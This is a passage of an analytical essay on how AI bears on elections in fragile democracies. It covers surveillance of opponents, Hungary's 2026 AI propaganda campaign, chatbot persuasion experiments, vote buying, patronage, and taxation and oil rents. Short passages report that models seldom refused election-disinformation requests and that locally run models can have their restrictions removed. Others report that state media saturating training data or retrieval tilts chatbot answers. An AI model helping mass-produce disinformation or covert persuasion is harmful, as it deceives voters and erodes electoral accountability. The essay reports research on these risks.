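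Would-be candidates have more to lose from surveillance than other citizens because they have to attract attention. In Georgia, recordings that appear to have leaked from the security service in 2021 exposed intimate details about journalists, activists and clergy. Someone with something embarrassing in their own or a relative's past may decide not to stand, a decision that voters never learn about and no court can overturn.

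Donors are easy to find because banks keep records. When Georgian prosecutors froze the accounts of the funds that paid protesters' fines, they stopped many small donors at once. Business owners with government contracts are even easier to deter from donating. A ministry could use software that matches donations with tax files and procurement records to identify which of its suppliers support the opposition.

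Witnesses at the count are especially vulnerable because a party needs so many of them. Suppose it assigns two people to each of 10,000 polling stations, and each person has a 90% chance of turning up, independently of the other. About 100 stations will have no witness. If fear lowers the chance to 70%, about 900 stations will have none, and at 50%, about 2,500. Fear is also likely to be greatest where the ruling party is strongest, so the unwatched stations will be the ones where its officials can most easily alter the figures.

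Street cameras don't show how anyone votes. A Georgian who stops protesting because fines threaten her savings can still vote against the government in secret, and the fines may give her another reason to do so. Surveillance can therefore weaken an opposition's organisation while increasing the number of people who would vote for it. Weakening the opposition this way helps the government most when it can also keep strong candidates off the ballot or have the votes counted without observers.

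## Propaganda and persuasion by AI

A government that can watch its opponents but still faces elections also needs to influence what voters believe. AI can help by mass-producing images, videos and posts, by persuading people in one-on-one conversations, and through chatbots' answers to political questions. Governments already make heavy use of mass-produced content, but there is little evidence that it wins elections. Conversations with AI have strong persuasive effects in experiments, though these tested only people who agreed to take part.

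### Why a ruler needs to look competent

In an informational autocracy, the ruler keeps power mainly by controlling what people believe about him, with little open violence. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a leader whose ability citizens can't observe. Citizens infer it from their own living standards, from state propaganda, and from what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, on censoring the media, on buying the elite's silence, or on police to put down an uprising. But this leaves less money for raising living standards, and citizens take low living standards as a sign of incompetence.

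In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that informational autocracy has largely replaced dictatorship by mass terror. They document a decline in violence and growing efforts to hide the repression that remains. The line between an informational autocracy and a low-quality democracy is blurred, and a ruler who can lose an election has even more reason to look competent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that citizens think their president is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Bad years come 30% of the time under a competent president and 60% of the time under an incompetent one. After a bad year, citizens think there is a 33% chance that he is competent. State television then blames foreign enemies, with convincing footage. If a competent president can always produce such a broadcast but an incompetent one can do so only 40% of the time, seeing it raises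 their estimate to about 56%.

If AI lets any president produce footage that good, citizens who know this learn nothing from the broadcast, and their estimate stays at one in three. Propaganda can therefore lose its value once people notice how easy it is to make. Until they notice, an incompetent ruler benefits, and he may benefit for longer if people believe what they hear often even when they know better.

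AI makes propaganda much cheaper. It also makes censorship somewhat cheaper, because software can find critical posts faster than human censors can. It does little to help a ruler buy off a newspaper owner, who still wants money or contracts. According to Guriev and Treisman, in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, censoring the elite and buying it off are substitutes, but both are complements of propaganda. A broadcast persuades more people if no newspaper contradicts it. If they are right, cheaper propaganda should give rulers more reason to silence critics.

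That paper also finds that an incompetent ruler can survive as long as economic shocks are not too large, and that his reputation may even grow while living standards fall. The theory therefore predicts that propaganda will stop working if economic shocks are large enough.

### Images, videos and posts in bulk

A ruling party that controls state television could produce plenty of propaganda before AI. Generative AI saves it the cost of writers, actors and editors, and lets it respond to events within hours. Refusals by the models are unlikely to stop the party. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, which tested older models, found that only three of them refused a significant number of requests. A government can also run a model on its own computers and remove any restrictions.

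The attention of undecided voters is scarcer than political advertising. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put a realistic estimate of the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. AI lets a party make more advertisements without making each one more persuasive, and the tenth video about the same threat probably adds less than the first.

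Hungary's 2026 election is the best-documented case of a government with a dominant media system adding AI material to its campaign. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party had won four elections in a row and used state advertising money to help put much of the media in the hands of allied owners. *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) calls the result an informational autocracy. This system had worked well in 2022. In an interview by Teczár (2026), *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, Krekó says that more than half of voters that year believed an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front in Ukraine.

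### Hungary's 2026 campaign

Fidesz again presented the election as a choice between war and peace. Its opponent was the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider who had broken with the government in 2024. In the most famous of Fidesz's AI videos, a Hungarian soldier is shot in the head at the Ukrainian front while his daughter cries for him at home. Another shows Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, calling Magyar. In one image, Magyar is led on a leash by Manfred Weber, a German conservative who heads the largest group in the European Parliament.

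Fülöp and Teczár (2026), fact-checkers at the Hungarian site Lakmusz, write in *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* that these videos were easy to recognise as AI but that the frightening images stayed with viewers. Labelling this kind of propaganda as synthetic would do little to counter it, because it works on emotions and doesn't need viewers to think the scene happened.

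The most deceptive operation didn't need AI. According to Konrad Bleyer-Simon of the European University Institute, quoted by the Croatian news site tportal, Fidesz forged a Tisza policy programme and passed it to the news site Index.hu. Index reported that Tisza planned large tax rises, and the document included a tax on pets. Tisza sued Index and other outlets that repeated the story, while Fidesz put the invented policies on posters across the country. Bleyer-Simon sees it as a new step for the government to manufacture evidence for its propaganda.

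Fidesz also lost advertising, its usual way of reaching people online. In 2024 it had spent more on online ads than anyone else in Europe, according to Krekó. The European Union then introduced transparency rules for political advertising, and by October 2025 Meta and Google had stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply. Ágnes Urbán, who directs the Hungarian research group Mérték Media Monitor, told Teczár that it was hard to overstate how important this change was. Hungary's parliament had not implemented the EU rules, so nobody could have enforced them there if the companies had kept running political ads.

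Fidesz found some ways around the ban. It organised supporters in closed Facebook groups, one with more than 61,000 members and another with more than 100,000, and asked them to like, share and comment on its posts. The groups ran over 4,000 advertisements to recruit members. A page called Heart of Hungary, officially a horse-riding society, paid to promote invented articles accusing Tisza politicians of recruiting citizens for the war. The articles reached at least 100,000 people in a week, tportal reports. Still, Fülöp and Teczár found that the total volume of advertising fell considerably and that Tisza got more engagement online than Fidesz.

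Surveys suggest that the campaign failed to persuade people outside Fidesz's core vote. The share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, according to Demeny and Krekó, and 62% rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war. Polling by Krekó's institute, Political Capital, found that most voters had seen AI-generated content and disapproved of it quite strongly. This is weaker evidence than the fall in the fear of war, because voters could have disapproved of the content and still felt afraid. A poll in June 2025 had already found that more Hungarians thought Magyar would be a competent prime minister than thought Orbán would. If Guriev and Treisman are right, an informational autocrat depends above all on the public believing that he is competent.

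Tisza won a two-thirds majority on 12 April 2026. It needed 133 of the 199 seats and won 138 according to early reports, or 141 according to later ones. The margin in seats exaggerates the change in opinion because Hungary's electoral rules favour the largest party, as they did when they helped Fidesz in 2014.

### Why Fidesz lost

Researchers and journalists in Hungary offer at least five explanations, and most of them could be true together.

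One explanation is the economy. Before the election, some commentators argued that economic data could predict the result and that propaganda made little difference. Urbán thinks their predictions held up well. This would fit the theory that an informational autocrat survives until the economy gets bad enough. Demeny and Krekó object that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new, and that Fidesz had managed to blame others for them at three previous elections.

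Krekó puts more weight on the scandal that followed when Hungary's president, an Orbán ally, pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse. Fidesz had campaigned for years as the protector of children, and Krekó thinks its messages stopped working after the scandal.

Tisza's organising may also have mattered. Magyar campaigned from village to village, and people who had met him could compare the posters with their own impression of him. He also warned supporters about smears before they appeared, sometimes using leaks from inside the government, so voters were expecting the attacks. Psychologists call this pre-bunking. Experts and journalists gave similar warnings about Russian interference, although Fülöp and Teczár found the Russian operations surprisingly weak. Teczár estimates that at least 90% of the disinformation came from inside Hungary.

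Or the AI material may have been bad. Urbán thinks Fidesz started using AI too early and too crudely, and that even unsophisticated voters could tell the images were manipulated. She also suspects researchers paid too little attention to people who never believed the propaganda. Seeing it may have pushed many of them, especially the young, to become politically active.

One election isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for the next government that tries this. If the problem was crude material, better video and more patience could fix it, but better video would help very little if voters had stopped trusting the sender. If the advertising ban made the difference, the result is a poor guide to countries where a ruling party can still buy unlimited political advertising.

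One defeat also cannot show that propaganda has no effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that propaganda raised Fidesz's share of the vote by 5 points while the economy and the scandal lowered it by 15. Fidesz would still have lost, even though the propaganda worked. Measuring its effect would require knowing how Hungary would have voted without it, which nobody can observe. The same problem applies to the four elections that Fidesz won, which people often cite as proof that propaganda works. The defeat does show that a dominant media system and a large supply of AI videos are not enough to win when voters have a credible alternative and officials count the votes honestly.

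Fidesz's leaders may also have misled themselves. Demeny and Krekó argue that the party's own people came to believe that the opposition was weak and victory certain, which made it harder for them to see Tisza's appeal and change course. A ruler who fills the media with praise loses one way to learn that people are turning against him.

### Conversations that change minds

Experiments can provide the comparison that an election lacks, because researchers randomly assign who hears which message. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They ran similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before national elections in 2025.

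The American conversations moved people by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. Americans who had talked to the Harris chatbot were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who had talked to the Trump chatbot. The gaps were larger in Canada, at 8 and 10 points for the two main candidates, and in Poland, at 9 and 6 points. The chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, normally raised his support by 7 points, but by only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

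Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling models to supply information was more persuasive than telling them to use stories or moral appeals, but it also made them less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims fell from roughly 80% to 60% under that instruction.

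Two of their findings matter especially for governments. The first is that giving the models information about the person they were talking to made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no clear gain from interaction either. A government that has collected its citizens' data would therefore find it less useful for persuading them than people often fear. However, neither team gave the models anything like someone's private messages.

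Small models can also be made very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used that reply each time. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A government could do the same without the help or permission of any AI company.

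Some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues, with 6,923 people. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

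| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
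| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive the conversation was. Accuracy mattered much less, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied to them.

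The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers when real money was involved. In a final experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A single conversation a year before an election would therefore achieve very little. Whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect is probably the most important open question about AI persuasion.

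### A paid listener and a wary citizen

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. Conversations in the 2026 experiments on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, with no television contradicting the chatbot. A ruling party that messages voters can't count on these conditions. Most people will ignore its messages, and those who reply will disproportionately be its own supporters.

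Suppose a party in a country of 8 million voters invites a million of them to chat. If 3% have a full conversation, and it makes each of them 5 percentage points more likely to vote for the party, the party gains 1,500 votes, or about 0.02% of the electorate. If only a third of the effect lasts until polling day, it gains 500. Paying people to listen would reach more of them, but buying their votes directly might work at least as well.

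Trust is another difference. A university or a government research institute arranged the conversations in the experiments, and participants had no particular reason to think that their partner was lying. A citizen who believes that the ruling party would claim success whatever had happened has good reason to ignore its claims, whether it makes one or thirty-seven, as with the broadcast that any president could produce. Distrust probably matters more when the subject is a ruler in office than when it is a policy issue, because people already have years of experience of him. The effects in the experiments were smallest for Harris and Trump, about whom most Americans had already made up their minds.

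A government can get round distrust by hiding that it is the source of a message. It could run thousands of accounts that pose as nurses, farmers or disappointed opposition voters. Participants in the 2026 experiments weren't told whether their partner was human, and were still persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. But a wary citizen would learn far more from a label that named the ruling party than from one that only mentioned AI. Exposing who runs the accounts is likely to be a better defence than labelling them as AI, and it depends on journalists who can still investigate.

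All these experiments took place in democracies with competitive media, so they can't show whether AI persuasion would be stronger or weaker where the state dominates broadcasting. People there may be more suspicious of political messages, or they may have fewer facts with which to resist them.

### What chatbots say about the government

People who ask a chatbot a question have chosen to listen, and they usually don't think of the answer as coming from a party. If half of those 8 million voters use a chatbot, and a slant in its answers makes them 1 percentage point more likely to support the government, the government gains 40,000 votes. A ruler can try to produce such a slant by regulating the chatbot or by filling the web with text it learns from.

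China's 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a chatbot to the public, and 238 services registered in 2024. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

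Pan and Xu caution that they haven't proved regulation caused the gap. It did shrink on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that Chinese models are simply worse or more cautious. The one Chinese model in the study that predated the rules also refused least, at 10%, though it came from an academic team that may have had other priorities.

Chinese models also seem to be strictest about requests to organise people. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country or the kind of activity. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. An earlier study of Chinese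 social media found that censors had the same priority.

Restrictions built into a Chinese model remain in every downloaded copy, but they mostly protect China's rulers, which makes the model less useful to other governments. A Chinese model would probably help a Ugandan opposition party plan a rally in Kampala. To prevent this, Uganda's government would have to add its own restrictions and then stop people from using other chatbots. Few weak democracies have the expertise or the market power to do that.

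Influencing the training data takes less effort, because state media already publish the text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset matched Chinese state-coordinated media, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share was up to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. When they trained an open model further on as few as 6,400 state-coordinated articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese.

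Commercial models' answers are consistent with this. Human raters who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This last result is only a correlation. People in such countries may also praise the government online out of fear, and models would learn from that too. None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

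Chatbots are most exposed to state propaganda in small languages, because a few state outlets can supply much of the text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles and finds that they make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Its experiments also show that state media can change a chatbot's answers when the chatbot looks up articles while answering, so a ruler can influence answers without waiting for the next round of training. If a government's allies own most of the news sites in a language few foreigners read, that government may already have this influence without having planned it.

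Developers can filter state propaganda out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda from the training data of a model for European languages. It cites a French government agency's discovery of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. But a company has to know which outlets a government controls, and it has much less commercial reason to find out for a country of 5 million people than for Russia.

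Foreign chatbots can also weaken an informational autocracy. An accurate answer about inflation or a corruption case gives citizens the kind of information that the informed elite provides in Guriev and Treisman's model. A ruler can keep a story out of a newspaper by giving its owner a government contract, but that won't change a foreign chatbot's answers. He can block the chatbot or pressure the company that runs it, but both are more visible than privately pressuring an editor.

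### Oppositions with cloned voices

Oppositions also use generative AI, often to replace something the government has taken away. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison before the February 2024 election, and the authorities were restricting his party's rallies. In December 2023 the party held a rally online instead. The party played a speech in a clone of Khan's voice, based on notes he had sent out through his lawyers, and told viewers that the voice was AI. Candidates backed by the party won more seats than any other group, though they had to run as independents. His rivals formed the government, and Khan stayed in prison.

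Khan's supporters wanted to hear from him and trusted his party to report what he had written, so an obviously artificial voice did no harm. Fidesz's videos looked better, but their audience was far more sceptical. Khan's opponents could use the same technology, however, and just before the vote, fake recordings circulated in which candidates from his party appeared to call for a boycott.

After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, journalists risked arrest for reporting on the protests. A group of independent outlets created two synthetic newsreaders, El Pana and La Chama, to present stories that human journalists had reported. Viewers could not identify the reporters by their faces or voices. State television had used synthetic presenters the year before, in clips that claimed the economy was doing well.

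Hungary's opposition also used AI, sometimes dishonestly. Magyar and his colleagues posted AI-generated images of themselves on imitation Time magazine covers. An outlet with ties to another opposition party made realistic fake interviews in which postal voters said they supported Fidesz. Fülöp and Teczár think the outlet meant to stir up hatred of postal voters, most of whom live abroad.

### True evidence that people call fake

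Once everyone knows that recordings can be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said two leaked recordings of him accusing colleagues of corruption were fake. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World disagreed about the first but judged the second authentic.

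In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by calling true stories about their scandals misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, this won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video was cheap to make, so video may offer less protection against such false claims now.

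The liar's dividend mostly helps whoever has more to hide, which in a weak democracy is usually the government. The government can also use police reports, forensic laboratories and the state broadcaster to support a denial. Recordings can still do damage, however. During Hungary's campaign, journalists published phone calls between Orbán and Vladimir Putin and between the Hungarian and Russian foreign ministers. Krekó thinks the calls helped turn the issue of Russian interference against Fidesz. They fitted what Orbán had been saying in public for years, so voters had little reason to think they were fake.

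## Money: patronage, taxes and income from AI

A ruling party can pay voters it can't persuade, give supporters public jobs, buy friendly coverage with state advertising, and award contracts to businesses that fund its campaigns. Most governments raise the money for this by taxing voters, so taxpayers have some leverage over a ruler even between elections. Several writers on advanced AI fear that income from AI will remove that leverage.

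### Buying votes and checking delivery

Vote buying is more common than people admit. After Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections, Ezequiel Gonzalez-Ocantos and colleagues asked voters directly whether anyone had offered them a gift or favour for their vote, and about 3% said yes. The researchers also showed people a list of campaign activities and asked only how many they had experienced. Only some of the lists included vote buying. The difference in average answers between the two kinds of list implied that parties had made offers to 24% of voters, according to *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (2012).

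A secret ballot lets voters take a party's money and still vote as they like. Parties therefore use brokers, local organisers who know their neighbours well enough to guess who voted as agreed. Susan Stokes, who studied brokers in Argentina, called the result "perverse accountability" in 2005, because parties hold voters accountable instead of the reverse. Some brokers ask for a phone photo of the marked ballot. Others pay supporters to turn up or opponents to stay home, since anyone can see who comes to a polling station.

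Brokers may keep the money, so a party has to check them too, which it can do by comparing their promises with local results. If a broker fails to deliver 30 votes, the party's share falls by 10 percentage points at a station where 300 people vote, but by only 1 point where 3,000 do. Miguel Rueda found in *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation* (2017) that vote buying in Colombia was more common where polling stations were smaller. Results for each station, which let Venezuela's opposition prove fraud, are therefore also useful to parties that buy votes.

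Rulers don't always gain from vote buying. Before the 2006 presidential election in São Tomé and Príncipe, Pedro Vicente arranged a campaign against vote buying in randomly chosen areas. He reports in *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2014) that the campaign made money less influential, lowered turnout and helped the incumbent. Challengers seem to have relied more on cash, probably because the incumbent had other things to offer.

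AI could help a party choose whom to pay. If a party gives $10 each to 100,000 people, and only 20,000 of them would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for someone else, each extra vote costs it $50. If better data doubles that number to 40,000, the cost falls to $25. But the most useful information may be personal knowledge that isn't in any database. Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter found that party middlemen in Paraguay targeted people who felt strongly obliged to return a favour, and knew who these people were from living among them.

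Governments have used official data in campaigns. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that Hungary's government had sent campaign messages to people who had given their contact details for other purposes, such as registering for a Covid vaccine. In India in 2019, the national identity authority complained to police about a company behind a campaign app for Andhra Pradesh's ruling party. The company appeared to hold identity data on about 78 million people. The party denied wrongdoing and lost the election heavily.

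Neither case involved using AI to buy votes, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a party using AI to check whether bribed voters voted as agreed. Image generators could make checking harder, because a voter can send the broker a fake picture of her ballot.

### Jobs, advertising and contracts

A public job is worth far more than a $10 payment, and the ruler can take it away. For *Patronage at Work* (2021), Virginia Oliveros surveyed almost 1,200 municipal employees in Argentina. She argues that they campaign for the mayor who hired them because they expect a new mayor to dismiss them or treat them worse. This gives them a reason to help even if nobody checks how they vote, so better monitoring would add little.

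Temporary work can give officials similar leverage. Hungary's public works scheme employed about 200,000 people at its peak. Isabela Mares and Lauren Young describe in *Conditionality and Coercion* (2019) how some rural mayors threatened to exclude people from the scheme if they voted against the mayor's preferred candidates. AI could reduce this kind of patronage by doing the work of clerks, but the ruler might keep the clerks so that he still has jobs to hand out.

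State advertising influences newspapers in much the same way. Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli compared government advertising in Argentina's four main newspapers with their front pages from 1998 to 2007. In months when a paper's advertising income from the government was one standard deviation higher, it gave about a quarter of a front page less to government corruption. This is a correlation, and the government may also have rewarded papers that were already friendly. Ádám Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs found stronger evidence of causation in Hungary by following media companies that changed owners. They found that government advertising shifted towards outlets whose owners had ties to the government, and that those outlets covered government corruption scandals less.

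Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, kept records of his bribes, which provide unusually good evidence of what it cost to buy off each check on the government's power. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) that he paid television owners about 100 times as much as he paid judges and politicians. They conclude that he feared television most, though the owners may also have cost more to bribe because their companies were profitable.

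Politicians can fund their campaigns by rewarding donors with public contracts. In *The Spoils of Victory* (2014), Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Neal Richardson compared public works companies in Brazil that had donated to candidates from the ruling Workers' Party who narrowly won or lost. They estimate that companies backing a winner got extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donation. At that rate, a company recovers its donation if it makes a profit of just over 7% on the extra contracts.

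Data matching can help outsiders expose favours like these. Transparency International's Ukrainian branch, for example, has used machine learning to flag suspicious public tenders. Surveillance contracts are harder to examine this way because the government can keep their terms secret on security grounds. A ruler can therefore use one to buy cameras and keep a donor's support, with less risk of exposure.

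### Why taxpayers have leverage

A ruler who uses taxes to fund jobs, advertising and police needs people to keep paying those taxes. According to a common historical account, rulers in early modern Europe sought more tax revenue from their subjects to pay for expensive wars, and their subjects demanded a say in government in return.

Taxpayers have more leverage when they supply more of the government's revenue. If a government gets 70% of its revenue from broad taxes and a third of taxpayers refuse to pay, it loses about 23% of its revenue and would probably struggle to pay salaries. If broad taxes supply only 20%, it loses less than 7%, which it could cover by borrowing or cutting a few projects.

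Taxpayers can have this effect without organising a strike, by hiding income, working for cash or moving abroad. The ruler can then make people more willing to pay, for example by spending the money on things they want, or force them to pay. Forcing them requires tax records and inspectors, and AI could make both cheaper. Software that finds undeclared houses in satellite pictures would raise revenue in any country, but it would also make it harder for people to refuse to pay. Broad taxation is therefore a weaker restraint on a government that can find every taxpayer.

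### The tax collectors of Kananga

The best experimental evidence that taxation leads people to demand more of a government comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government had barely tried to collect property tax there before 2016. That year, it sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods to register owners and ask them to pay on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* compared the two groups across 356 neighbourhoods with more than 27,000 properties.

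The share of owners who paid was 0.1% where no collectors came and 11.6% where they did. Weigel then counted the people who attended town hall meetings with officials or submitted an evaluation of the government. The tax campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

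Among people who had been asked to pay, those who paid didn't participate more than those who hadn't. This suggests that many were bargaining, rather than simply feeling entitled to something for their money. In most comments at the meetings, people asked for public services or more inclusive politics in exchange for paying tax in future. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

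Weigel thinks bargaining fits the evidence best, but not perfectly, because some people came even though they had already paid and couldn't threaten to refuse. The tax campaign also made the government look more capable, which may have convinced people it was worth complaining.

The experiment provides less evidence about elections. Weigel wrote on a World Bank blog that Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, so he worked with the provincial government to create other ways for citizens to take part. Three-quarters of the people at the meetings were men. He measured citizens' demands, not whether the government met them. According to a post for the tax research centre ICTD, the campaign was also most people's first contact with tax collectors, so it can't show how they would react to later tax increases.

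### Which taxes make people ask questions

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* reports identical experiments on representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans. About half of the participants took action to monitor the government's money, whether it came from taxes, oil or aid. This may be because people think of all public money as theirs.

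Another is that they don't notice many of the taxes they pay. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that, across countries, the link between taxation and accountability holds mainly for direct taxes, such as those on income and property. In their Ugandan experiments, taxes hidden in prices, such as VAT, gave people only a limited sense that the budget was theirs. Hidden taxes now supply most tax revenue worldwide. A government that gets 50% of its budget from VAT and 20% from other broad taxes may therefore face little more pressure than the one in the 20% example.

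To increase the demand for accountability, taxes also need to take something that people regard as their own. *Accountability and taxation*, another experiment, separated the effect of earning money by working from the effect of holding it before the government collects it. Taxation increased the demand for accountability when people had both earned the money and held it. Citizens would normally neither earn income from AI nor hold it before the government does. If a government gave every citizen a share of that income and then taxed some of it back, they would hold the money first but wouldn't have earned it, so the tax might not restore the pressure for accountability.

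Rulers can weaken the link by lowering taxes. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* notes that direct taxation of poor citizens there has decreased, often with cuts timed to win support. Tax bargaining can also be partisan. In Sierra Leone, a trial let citizens discuss local budgets by mobile phone, but they became more willing to pay tax only if they already supported the incumbent government, according to IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?*

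These studies make the tax link plausible but conditional. It is probably strongest when the state taxes people directly and they can still refuse to pay. Many governments in weak democracies already avoid both conditions.

### The dispute about oil

Oil states are the closest example of what happens when a ruler doesn't need his citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them "rentier states" because they live on rents, or income well above the cost of production. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries were less democratic than otherwise similar ones. He proposed that their governments can keep taxes low, spend freely on patronage and pay for large security forces.

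Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. They assembled data going back to 1800, compared each country with its own past, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to block democracy.

In reply, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data but letting the effect of oil change over time. They also found no strong evidence of an oil curse before about 1980. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When they raised the threshold for counting as an oil producer from $100 to $500 of oil income per person, the rate was five times as high.

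Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s, those countries' governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the profits went to them. Most of Haber and Menaldo's long record therefore covers years when oil could hardly have freed a government from depending on its taxpayers.

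They also disagree about the right comparison. Haber and Menaldo followed 53 countries that relied on resources and judged that 45 were unharmed or better off, since most became more democratic in the end. Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil became more democratic faster, so a country that made progress may still have become less democratic than it would have been without oil.

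Better budget data support Andersen and Ross's explanation. In *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), Prichard, Salardi and Segal found a large resource curse that came from changes in government revenue rather than the value of the resources a country produced. They attribute much of the earlier disagreement to poor revenue data, which led many researchers to measure production instead.

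This hasn't ended the dispute. Ross (2015) sees robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. But Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think the field may be further from a consensus than it was a decade earlier. According to Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, researchers still disagree about whether a general resource curse exists, but there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

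Oil income that helps an authoritarian government survive doesn't necessarily destroy a democracy. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while it was a major oil producer. In Guyana, where companies discovered huge oil reserves in 2015, Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil hasn't transformed politics as the resource curse predicts. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, find that the effect of a discovery differs from country to country, and countries that were already fairly democratic seem to have avoided the harm. The evidence is therefore most worrying for electoral autocracies, where income that doesn't depend on citizens could help a vulnerable ruler survive.

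### From oil to AI

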